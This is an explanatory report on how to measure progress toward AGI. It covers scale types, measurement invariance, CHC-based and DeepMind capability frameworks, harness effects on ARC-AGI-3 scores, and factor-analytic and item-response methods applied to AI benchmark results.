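# Measuring proto-AGI systems without a human-level reference point

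## What is being measured and which reference points are missing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches or surpasses people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, and not just at one of them. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It caught on partly out of frustration. Much of the field was then building machines that did one thing well, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and the new term was an attempt to get back to the older goal of a broadly capable machine, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

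A proto-AGI is a system with some breadth of capability that people regard as a step toward AGI but not as AGI itself. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, used the word for an architecture still being completed, Goertzel's own OpenCog, which combines several kinds of memory, each with its own learning process. Fifteen years later, Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, judged GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, to be "Proto-AGI" based on what it can do. Used this way, the word raises questions of measurement, namely how far the system has come and in which respects.

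### The vocabulary of measurement

Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 algebra questions correctly. That is its *performance*, its score on one particular set of tasks. A *capability* is what a system can do across tasks of a kind. The conclusion that this system can do algebra is an inference about capability, because the system was tested on only those 100 questions. A *dimension* is one capability that evaluators measure separately, such as planning or long-term memory. A *profile* reports a system's levels on all the measured dimensions side by side.

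How reliably we can infer capability from performance depends on the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the capability its makers say it measures. An algebra test partly measures reading if it is written in difficult English, and recall if its questions leaked into a model's training data.

Numbers also need an *anchor*, a fixed point or unit that gives them meaning. The Celsius scale, for example, uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Such anchors depend on agreement more than people tend to think. The metre began as an agreed fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, as Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They see no objection in principle to setting up scales for cognitive capabilities the same way.

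The type of scale determines which operations on the numbers are valid. The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the usual classification of scales in 1946.

- On an *ordinal* scale only the order counts. The winner of a race beat the runner-up, perhaps by an inch and perhaps by a minute.
- An *interval* scale has equal steps. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the difference between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero is only the point where water freezes.
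- A *ratio* scale has a true zero as well, so a four-hour task really does take twice as long as a two-hour one.

Benchmark percentages are on a ratio scale as counts of correct answers, but as measures of capability they are usually ordinal at best. If half the questions on a test are easy and half are very hard, going from 40% to 50% and going from 50% to 60% are very different achievements. Even the order of models can depend on the mix of questions. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with better legal knowledge can therefore have a higher plain average despite being much worse at chemistry.

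### No finished AGI to compare with

No system is universally accepted as AGI, so an AGI test can't be checked against a known case the way a thermometer can be checked in boiling water. This is partly because definitions of AGI differ. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects several. OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind's definition requires only matching people at most cognitive tasks. Leaked documents from Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits, which is a contractual trigger more than a description of a mind. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

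Astra is a very strong system, but its launch did little to settle what counts as AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes the company has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model's success on ARC Prize's puzzles impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports objections from other specialists.

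Without an accepted example of AGI, there is no reference for which dimensions a finished system needs or how high it must score on each, so "60% of the way there" has no clear meaning. DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework still grades systems in stages. Goertzel and Wigmore suspect a more fundamental problem, that partial progress may be inherently hard to test.

### No stable population of AI systems

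Psychologists also measure intelligence without a finished example of it. An IQ of 100 is the average of a *reference population*, not an amount of anything. A reference population is the group of people (or systems) whose results define what a score means. The glossary of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses the term "populational" for measurements that depend on the whole population of test-takers. AI systems could perhaps serve as their own reference population.

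One difficulty is that nobody knows what the population of test-takers is. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on a single public leaderboard, but many of them derive from a handful of originals, and some are specialists, for example in writing code. It is hard to imagine a representative sample of these models. It is also unclear whether one model counts as one test-taker. Some researchers treat a model as an individual, while others treat it as a distribution of respondents because instructions can make it answer as many different characters.

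Human norms drift over decades, but a population of models changes much faster, and Romero and colleagues call it a "very volatile" point of reference. A system that beats 90% of its contemporaries in January may beat only half of its contemporaries in December without having changed.

The choice of reference systems also affects how well the measurement works. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a method that judges models in pairs and calibrates the results on a small set of reference models. Removing strong reference models damaged the predictions far more than removing weak ones, and the paper suggests that strong references matter most when the model under test surpasses much of the set. This makes frontier systems hard to measure, because few or no models are stronger than the newest one.

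### No guarantee that human norms carry over

Human test norms are plentiful and fairly stable, but it is unclear whether they keep their meaning when a machine takes the test. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

The property at stake is *measurement invariance*: a test measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups of test-takers. Write ξ for the trait, X for the score and g for the group. Invariance then requires

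F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of scores. In words, among test-takers who share the same level y of the trait, it makes no difference to the scores which group they belong to. To check this, researchers often model each test item as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

The loading λ_i measures how strongly answers to item i vary with the trait, α_i is a constant bias and ε_i is noise. Estimating these parameters separately from people's answers and language models' answers gives two sets of estimates. If the two sets differ significantly, full invariance fails, and equal scores may not mean equal levels of the trait.

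Personality tests show how this goes wrong. They contain pairs of opposed statements, such as "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", and the scorer reverses the answers to the second kind. A model that agrees with everything answers 4 out of 5 to both. After reversal the answers count as 4 and 2, which average to 3. In one human reference sample the averages ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model looks normal even though its score reflects only a habit of agreeing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment in which three language models took a standard personality inventory. Agreement bias reached 1.5 points on the answer scale, and the five-factor structure found in human answers was missing, even where the usual check of internal consistency gave good results. Those models are now old, but according to the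 same summary, the tendency to give socially desirable answers increases with a model's capability.

The scores also don't predict much. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the results with the models' behavior in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behavior, and in some cases the correlation was negative.

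This evidence concerns attitudes and personality, where a model describes itself, so it carries over only in part to reasoning tests, which have right answers. With reasoning tests, the worry is that a score may not imply the same other abilities in a machine as in a person. Goertzel remarked in 2011 that people who do well on verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, whereas the programs that solved analogies at the time had none. Mitchell says the same of school and bar exams, where a machine may not be able to do what a person with the same score can do. Romero and colleagues, however, cite experiments on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams in which measures of difficulty tracked the success of language models. They argue that human and machine errors do correlate, given a good measure of difficulty. Invariance may hold for some tests and fail for others, so researchers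 need to check it for each test.

### What "human level" can mean

Evaluators can still compare AI systems with people. Burnell and colleagues propose giving both the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting what share of the people each system outperforms. Romero and colleagues want better norms and say explicitly that they do not want to drop humans as a reference. Even Sühr and colleagues, who argue in their title that evaluators should stop using human tests, grant that such comparisons can offer valuable insight. The disagreement is about what the comparisons show. A properly run experiment is enough to establish that a system solved more of a set of problems than 80% of the people who tried them. The claim that the system reasons better than 80% of people is about a capability rather than performance, so it also requires construct validity and measurement invariance.

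Human level also depends on which people are used as the reference. Fletcher and Khan note that the usual definitions of AGI could refer to the best human at each task, a randomly chosen human, or an average over everybody. Burnell and colleagues would sample adults with at least an upper secondary education, while Romero and colleagues aim for the world's population. On one set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the relevant fields average about 70%. A system scoring 60% is below human level if those experts set the standard, but probably far above it if the general public does.

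Even when the comparison population is fixed, the systems' own abilities are uneven. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about whether every network without a bridge (a link whose removal would split it) has a collection of loops that uses each link exactly twice. Hardly anyone alive could have done that. Yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored low on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. On the public leaderboard for one of the games, no frontier model got past the first level, though ARC Prize says people can solve every game. GPT-6 Astra, released about five weeks later, had helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers and scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's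 standard test of the games.

A system like that has no single position relative to people, because it is near the top of the human range on one dimension and below most people on another. To combine several dimensions into one number, an *aggregate score*, someone must decide how much proving theorems counts relative to winning puzzle games. The score then depends on that decision as much as on the system.

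### Model or system

OpenAI attributed Sol's poor score to the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and determines what it retains between steps. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning available and one that compressed long histories so the model could keep using them. Sol's score tripled, reaching 38.3% by the news site The Decoder's count, and Sol completed all six levels of the game in which no model had passed the first.

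ARC Prize ran Astra in two setups. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its "provider adapter" preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Every cell of this table uses the same model, and "effort" sets how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
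| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The widely reported scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, come from different effort settings, but the gap at equal effort is still 36 to 60 points. More reasoning raises the score substantially with the standard harness but barely changes it with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in December, again only with the adapter.

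A score belongs to a combination of model, harness and settings, so Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The adapter solves no puzzles. It lets the model reuse its own earlier work, which a human player does without any special arrangement. Even the standard harness supplies a notebook, so it doesn't test the bare model either. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, takes roughly the same view in The Decoder. He considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them, and accepts differences between companies as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

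Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and outsiders often cannot separate its parts. They concede that this is a little like deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system must answer unaided, but only the ability to search if it has internet access. They argue that the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

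## Dimensions borrowed from human psychology

A profile of a proto-AGI needs a list of dimensions. Most researchers who have drawn up such a list started with people, the only example of general intelligence they had. They could draw on more than a century of work by psychologists classifying human abilities. The resulting lists look similar at first but differ in what counts as an ability. They are all based on the assumption that divisions between abilities that hold among people are informative about machines.

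### How test scores become abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, underlies a person's results on all kinds of mental tests. Later psychologists came to doubt that one number was enough. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives two reasons for the doubt. The same person can be good in one domain and much worse in another, and two people with the same overall level can have very different strengths.

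The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, accommodates both views. It puts general intelligence at the top, divides it into broad abilities such as visual processing, and divides those into many narrow ones, such as spatial scanning. The theory grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many test scores with a few hidden variables. It extends the one-trait model from the previous section to several traits, or factors:

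X_i = α_i + λ_i1 F_1 + λ_i2 F_2 + … + ε_i

Suppose a large group of people take two verbal tests (vocabulary and general information) and two spatial tests (mental rotation and paper folding). Scores on the two verbal tests correlate at 0.64, as do scores on the two spatial tests, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.32. Two factors, one verbal and one spatial, reproduce this pattern. If every test loads 0.8 on its own factor and zero on the other, tests that share a factor should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the two factors correlate at 0.5, tests with different factors should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

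These two factors would be broad abilities. People who are high on one tend to be high on the other, so the analyst can repeat the procedure one level up. If each broad ability has a loading of about 0.71 on a general factor, that factor explains their correlation of roughly 0.5 (0.71 × 0.71). Real data are messier, so the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep, and several solutions may fit about equally well.

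*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though it also cites critics of the model. By the 2000s, publishers had revised almost all major clinical intelligence tests to reflect CHC.

However, factor analysis only detects differences between people. If everyone could remember yesterday's conversations equally well, scores for that ability would not correlate with anything, and the method would miss it no matter how important it was. Machines may vary in ways that people don't, and may lack something that every healthy person has.

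### Ten domains and one percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. They derived ten domains from CHC's broad abilities and gave each 10 percentage points, so that 100% means AGI. These are their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
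| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, understanding other minds, adapting to unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
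| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

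GPT-5 lost three reasoning points, two on induction and one on adaptation, which the battery measures with a card-sorting task whose rule the test-taker must work out from feedback. In working memory, it got full marks for text, one point out of four for images and none for sound. In retrieval, both models earned four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). Neither model earned a point on the storage tests, which include ordinary requests such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day.

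A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not process images or audio. Much of the measured progress toward AGI between 2023 and 2025 therefore consisted of new inputs and outputs.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the domains from psychology but set the weights themselves. Speech recognition is worth four points and planning is worth one, so failing at speech recognition lowers a model's score four times as much as failing at planning. They say that they weighted the domains equally to prioritize breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the score for each domain. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average because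 it lets strengths hide weaknesses.

Each domain also has a ceiling, because the standard is an educated adult. The percentage measures how much of that adult's range a system covers, not how far it exceeds that range in any one area. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so GPT-5.6 Sol would have earned no extra points for proving the cycle double cover conjecture in 2026.

The framework specifies tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This protects the framework against saturation and against companies that train on test questions, but two graders may reach different totals. The framework also stipulates that 100% represents a person who has mastered everything on the list, which many college graduates have not.

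In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and its GPT-5 profile no longer describes current models. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reviewed the 43 points GPT-5 was missing and named the ARC-AGI puzzles as a reasoning test on which models were still below human level. A year later, according to Faisal, the best entry in the ARC Prize competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. A competition entry's result doesn't transfer directly to a general-purpose model, but the gap has clearly narrowed.

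GPT-6 Astra has many benchmark results but no comparable profile. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The mathematics result is impressive, but GPT-5 already had the maximum score in the mathematics domain.

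### DeepMind's levels and faculties

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Google DeepMind's first framework, compared nine existing definitions of AGI. It concluded that a good definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, cover both breadth and depth, and describe the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. It did not require physical abilities or deployment, but it called for tests that resemble tasks people value. The resulting grid has columns for narrow and general systems and rows for depth, but no list of abilities.

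| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
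| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system reaches a level by meeting its threshold on most cognitive tasks, but the framework did not specify which tasks to include. The comparison group also changes from task to task. "Skilled adults" means adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The median of such a group can be much harder to reach than the median of the population.

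The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues fills in the missing list. It has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Problem solving and social cognition complete the ten. They are composite faculties, because they require several of the basic ones to work together.

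The evidence behind this list includes experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, as well as correlations between test scores. Studies of patients can reveal distinctions that factor analysis misses. If a brain injury removes one ability and leaves another intact, the two are separable, even if all healthy people have both. Burnell and colleagues cite evidence of this kind for separating low-level perception, such as detecting edges, from the recognition of objects and scenes.

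Lists based on human psychology can differ, though, as DeepMind's faculties and the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues show. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score. DeepMind leaves it out of the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and recommends measuring it separately. Understanding other minds is worth two points out of a hundred in the Hendrycks scheme, while DeepMind includes it in social cognition, which is a whole faculty. DeepMind also treats knowledge as part of memory. The Hendrycks scheme, which is based on CHC theory, has no separate domains for attention or metacognition.

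Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues disagree more deeply about memory. Models can make up for a lack of long-term storage by keeping a long history in working memory, and for unreliable recall by searching the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, partly because keeping a long history takes a lot of computation and fails over days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues think the split between short-term and long-term memory describes human brains and may not apply to machines, so they would test only how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long. A system that kept perfect notes for a year would pass their test, whereas an evaluator using the Hendrycks scheme would first have to decide whether note-taking counts as memory. Burnell and colleagues' DeepMind approach seems better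 suited to comparing very different machines, while the CHC-based approach of Hendrycks and colleagues is better for predicting where a workaround will fail.

#### From tasks to a profile

DeepMind's protocol has three stages. First, evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target specific abilities, stay secret so that models cannot train on them, and vary in format and in difficulty for people. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Second, a large, demographically representative sample of educated adults does the same tasks. Third, the evaluators calculate the system's percentile on each faculty. They should also report the uncertainty, because the same model can give very different answers to the same question.

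The three systems profiled in the paper are all hypothetical. One has marked weaknesses, one is above the human median on every faculty, and one is at the very top of the human range in all of them.

The middle profile is harder to meet than it sounds. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer are above it on all ten. If the faculties were independent, the share would be (1/2)^10, or about one person in a thousand. Human abilities correlate, which raises the share. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share is 1/11, or about 9%. So a machine slightly better than the median on every faculty would have a more even profile than most people. A machine that failed this standard could still be as capable overall as a typical person.

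#### What the competition produced

Existing tests covered some of the ten faculties poorly, so in March 2026 Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle invited the public to build new tests. According to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues, the competition had $200,000 in prizes and five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a post on zxsimon's personal blog, explains the design of Turn Bench, one of the winning entries in the executive-functions track. Turn Bench consists of simple turn-based games in which the best strategy changes partway through. In the Farm Games, the player either gathers resources directly or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and then the goal shifts. In one run, Claude Haiku wrote that committing to the farm had been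 a critical mistake, but concluded that it must finish what it had started and kept building. The Battle Games are a simplified Pokémon fight in which the player has to discover which creature beats which. Qwen3-30B found an ideal matchup on its third turn but spent about ten more turns checking the alternatives, by which time the rules were about to reverse.

These are recognizable failures of flexibility and planning in games that all five testers in the human baseline found quite trivial. Five testers are enough to show that the games are easy for some people, but far too few to calculate a percentile. zxsimon also points out that a score depends on how well the prompt brings out a model's ability, and admits that Turn Bench does not closely match real work or show that its results hold when the wording changes.

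The same post discusses measuring metacognition by having a model bet on its answers, which could work better than asking it how sure it is. If a right answer wins $1, a wrong answer loses $3 and abstaining costs nothing, a player who wants to maximize expected winnings should answer only when more than 75% sure. If the model plays to maximize its winnings, its choices reveal its confidence, whatever it claims.

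Kaggle published the results on June 1. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an undated opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It mostly complains about another winning entry, which commenters on Hacker News considered obviously AI-written. That suspicion makes the independent checks in DeepMind's protocol look more necessary, although authorship doesn't settle whether a benchmark measures what it should.

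DeepMind's next public benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, tests reliability rather than the ten faculties. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduced the 544-prompt benchmark on November 24. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes the questions as simple, but a model has to get them right every time. This addresses the variation between repeated answers that Burnell and colleagues list as a source of uncertainty.

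### A map from infancy to adulthood

The psychology of child development offers another way to divide up what is measured. In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers, including Ben Goertzel, met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to plan a route to human-level AGI. Adams and colleagues published the outcome in 2012. They drew a map from birth to adulthood, with test scenarios as milestones, instead of a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement system, which they considered practically impossible because human intelligence is so varied.

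One axis of the map follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided an individual child's development into four stages:

- *Sensorimotor*, up to age 2. Infants learn to reach, grasp and search for hidden objects.
- *Preoperational*, 2 to 6. Children acquire language and mental images but can't yet coordinate them logically.
- *Concrete operational*, 6 to adolescence. Children reason about categories and numbers.
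- *Formal operational*, from adolescence. Teenagers can reason about hypothetical cases.

The other axis comes from Lev Vygotsky, who emphasized the social side of development. Children first think aloud and later silently, they learn best from tasks just beyond what they can do alone, and they inherit tools such as books and calculators from their culture.

For the machine itself, Adams and colleagues adopted a slightly modified set of requirements from John Laird and Robert Wray. Eight of these describe the agent, its tasks and its environment. For example, the environment should be complex and open, other agents should affect the outcome, and the agent should exist over the long term with limited computing power. Twelve more describe the cognitive architecture, the system's overall design. It should take on new tasks without reprogramming, use large bodies of diverse knowledge, learn continually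 and "realize a symbol system." This last requirement differs from DeepMind's approach because it concerns the system's internal workings. Evaluators can observe whether a system learns a new task, but people could argue indefinitely about whether a large neural network contains a symbol system.

The group described seven scenarios. In one, a system has to learn video games that its developers have never seen. It gets only the picture, the sound and the controls, and has to work out the goal by experimenting. The ARC-AGI-3 games closely resemble this. Another is a preschool for robots or virtual agents, with corners for building blocks, conversation and ball games. Evaluators there could adapt the tests that psychologists already use for young children. In a third, the system works through the grade-school reading curriculum, from picture books to judging an author's purpose.

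Child development suggests ordering abilities from simple to complex. Adams and colleagues listed 14 areas of competence but declined to rank them, since some research programs began with perception and movement while others began with language and logic. Later results support that choice. In 2025 GPT-5 had full marks in calculus, which belongs at the top of Piaget's scale, yet Khoja and Hiscott reported that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, a test of whether the events in a video are physically possible. Children develop a sense of how objects behave years before they can do algebra, so a child who can do calculus has almost certainly passed the earlier milestones. The same can't be assumed of a machine, so each milestone needs its own test.

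### Whether the structure holds in machines

The same problem affects the other lists. Among people, an ability is informative partly because of what it predicts. Goertzel's case of programs that solved verbal analogies and could do little else is an early example of such a prediction failing. GPT-4 may be another. People who can hold and manipulate more in working memory tend to reason better, so a psychologist can use one as a rough guide to the other. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got the two available points for working memory with text, but GPT-4 got none of the ten points for reasoning and GPT-5 got seven. The memory test would not have distinguished the two models, although Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of GPT-5's improvement with long texts counts under reading instead.

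Two systems can only illustrate the problem, because a correlation computed from two systems is always plus or minus one, or undefined if they tie. A proper test of measurement invariance would give the same tasks to many people and many models and compare the factor loadings. The ten-domain study has scores for too few models to do this, and DeepMind's paper has none. The more systematic comparisons concern personality, and the human five-factor structure did not appear in a 2023 experiment with three language models. However, Romero and colleagues cite findings that measures of difficulty tracked models' success at addition and anagrams. These results are compatible, because tasks can be hard for both people and machines even if abilities correlate differently in the two groups.

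There is good evidence that the meaning of a score on a reasoning test can depend on the test's format. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test, the test-taker works out which piece is missing from a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people when the models were given the images. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given text descriptions of the same puzzles, which put them above most people.

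The factor model explains how this can happen. Suppose the score on a puzzle depends on both reasoning, R, and visual perception, V:

X_i = α_i + λ_i R + μ_i V + ε_i

Almost everyone who takes the test sees the shapes easily, so V has about the same value, V₀, for all of them. A psychologist who looks only at human scores will therefore treat μ_i V₀ as part of the constant α_i and conclude, correctly for people, that differences in scores reflect differences in reasoning. A model with weaker vision loses μ_i (V₀ − V) points even if it reasons as well as a person. Equal reasoning then doesn't give equal expected scores, so invariance fails.

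The gap between the text and image versions is a rough estimate of that loss. It is probably too high, since whoever writes the description has already picked out the relevant shapes. In an experiment that avoids this objection, an engineer enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. The models' scores dropped sharply, while people would hardly notice the difference. The models' vision has improved since 2025, so these estimates may be out of date, but the same thing can happen wherever a test relies on something people can take for granted.

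DeepMind replies that human faculties are a practical starting point. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and they are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that do not fit the list. They defend a more modest hypothesis, that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to such tasks. zxsimon makes the same complaint from a test builder's perspective, saying that decades of evidence link human tests to professional success but that little such evidence exists for language models.

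The reply works if evaluators use the list as a checklist, since a checklist doesn't require abilities to correlate in machines as they do in people. Each item must matter for something, and evaluators must test it directly by more than one method so that they don't mistake poor vision for poor reasoning. The reply doesn't justify inferring a whole faculty from a few narrow tests, because such inferences rely on correlations that researchers have established for people but not for machines.

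A checklist of human abilities can also omit abilities that AI systems have and people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the direct generation of images. They added one such ability to their list, the perception of text directly, without seeing or hearing it. Because this ability has no human equivalent, they propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. They could add it because they already knew that language models work this way. Researchers can look for abilities that nobody has thought of by applying factor analysis to the AI systems' own scores.

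## Dimensions extracted from the scores of AI systems

Researchers start with a table that has one row for each AI system and one column for each benchmark. If the systems that do well on one benchmark also do well on another, both benchmarks may depend on the same capability. Researchers can therefore try to explain the scores on many benchmarks with a few hidden dimensions, without deciding beforehand what those dimensions are. They usually find very few, and often one explains much more of the variation in scores than the others. They disagree about whether that dimension resembles general intelligence, because it could also come from the way companies build models and from the choice of tests.

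### From a table to a few factors

Factor analysis works the same way for AI systems as for people, except that each test-taker is a model. The researcher first rescales each benchmark's scores to the same average and spread, then calculates the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that captures as much of the variation between systems as possible. If there are three benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.8, the three weights are equal and the sum captures (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or 87%, of the variation. If the correlations were only 0.2, it would capture 47%.

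Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Factor analysis also gives each benchmark an error term for mislabeled answers, luck and anything else that affects only that benchmark. Principal component analysis has no error term, so some of this noise ends up in the components, as Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Researchers use both methods on AI scores, so the percentages they report are only roughly comparable.

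A table with twenty columns has twenty principal components, most of them trivial. Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many to keep. They generate random tables of the same size, compute their components, and keep only the real components that are larger than the random ones.

Finally, someone has to name each factor based on which benchmarks load on it. Kearns describes two conditions for taking such a name seriously: tests of the same capability should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with tests of other things. If scores on one mathematics benchmark predicted scores on another no better than they predicted scores on history trivia, there would be no evidence of a separate mathematical capability.

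### Capability minus difficulty

The factor model treats a score as a straight-line function of capability, which can't be right near 0% or 100%. Item response theory, which came out of educational testing, replaces the line with an S-shaped curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

P is the probability that a system gets an item right, C is the system's capability, D is the item's difficulty and a is the slope. When capability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the probability rises as capability exceeds difficulty, so an item with a steep slope separates systems of similar capability well if they are near its difficulty, but provides little information about systems far above or below it. For multiple-choice questions, a common extension starts the curve at the score a guesser would get, such as 25% with four options. *AGI-Elo* (2025) takes a similar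 approach, rating test cases and models together as if they were opponents.

C and D come from the data, but the data do not fully determine them. Here are three versions of the same small example.

| | Original | Everything shifted by 100 | Everything stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of system A | 2 | 102 | 20 |
| Capability of system B | 1 | 101 | 10 |
| Difficulty of the item | 1 | 101 | 10 |
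| Slope | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| A's chance of success | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| B's chance of success | 50% | 50% | 50% |

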